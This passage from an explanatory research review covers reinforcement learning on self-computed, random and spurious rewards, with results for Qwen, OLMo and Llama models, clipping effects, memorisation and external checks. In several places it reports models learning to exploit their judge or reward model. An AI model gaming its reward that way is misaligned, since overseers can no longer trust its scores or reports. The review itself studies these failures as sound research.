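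He and colleagues tested self-checking by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown puzzles. Both models did much better than with a reward for confidence. Around step 200, reward accuracy dipped as the models began to exploit the judge, but then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. A version already trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. So the model must be able to check answers easily in practice, which depends partly on how well it follows the checking instructions.

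### Why random rewards can help

A better score after training on self-computed rewards doesn't prove that the rewards contained useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, on rewards that were uninformative or wrong.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
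| Agreement with the original model's majority vote | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that had won that vote | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Training could strengthen the model's helpful habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning. The model already did this in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training on the weak or wrong rewards, it wrote code in about 90% of answers or more. Just making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. Rewarding wrong answers may also have helped because many of them were close to correct and contained mostly sound reasoning.

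The gain from coin-toss rewards is harder to explain, because the rewards and penalties should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which in GRPO limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops a reward from raising it. The lower limit is 0.72, so clipping can stop a penalty from lowering it further. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen tokens that were already likely. When the researchers removed clipping, the consistent gain disappeared, though individual runs could still improve or get worse by chance.

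*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that Qwen had seen the test problems before. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave Qwen steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) linked the gains from spurious rewards to layers involved in recalling memorised answers.

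A third explanation is that stronger models benefit because more of their attempts are right, so random rewards do less damage. Its supporters say the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews these conflicting results, including experiments in which random rewards made models worse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that the effect extends beyond Qwen, with misleading rewards helping a Llama model on two kinds of reasoning task but not on the others it tested.

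Mao and colleagues show that neither memorisation nor the quality of the attempts can be the full explanation. They trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B on the same attempts and coin tosses, then tested them on synthetic arithmetic. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after some training on more task-focused data. When the earlier version wrote the attempts, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version wrote them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later version gained 13.7.

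The best of the later model's 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80%, but picking that run requires correct answers, which someone with only the random rewards wouldn't have. The average gains are therefore a better guide to what random rewards achieve by themselves.

The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained another OLMo version that started at 20.5%. The best run reached 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and no run exceeded 23% without it. The coin-toss rewards carried no information about correct answers, but they could strengthen mathematical behaviour that the prompt had already brought out.

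Self-computed rewards therefore need to be compared with random ones. In Zhao and colleagues' setting, random rewards caused collapse, while Intuitor improved steadily. The evidence for majority voting is more mixed. Shao and colleagues found that it often failed to help models outside the Qwen family, but Zuo and colleagues reported gains for several such models, including an average of 8.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

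### Which outside signals prevent collapse?

The most dependable reward comes from a check that training can't change. A program can run code against tests or evaluate a proposed integral at sample points, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify a formal proof. Such checks can still reward the wrong behavior if the tests are incomplete, as in the programming experiments described earlier.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that used external tools to check the votes in mathematics where no complete checker exists. A calculator can be used to reject a majority answer based on a shared arithmetic mistake, but not to detect a shared misreading of the question.

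A separate reward model can score responses to tasks that have no single right answer. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) used a fixed reward model, trained on human preferences, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering. Llama's average score on three chat benchmarks rose from 19.4 to 44.0, and the researchers found that a strong reward model was essential. A fixed reward model can't drift towards scoring every response highly, but the model being trained may still learn to exploit it, as happened with Zhao and colleagues' frozen confidence scorer.

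Verified labels can keep a self-judging model from drifting too far. In Dash and colleagues' runs, verified examples and a mild penalty for "yes" votes on failed answers brought the IFEval score to 75.6. Adding the model's own recent answers raised it to 76.3, and judging each item eight times instead of three raised it to 77.0. These gains are small, but the model got much worse without the safeguards.

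A few verified answers also help in deciding when to stop training, because a self-computed reward can keep rising while the model's accuracy collapses. With 100 test questions that the model never trains on, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 5 percentage points, so a fall from 60% to 40% would be easy to see.
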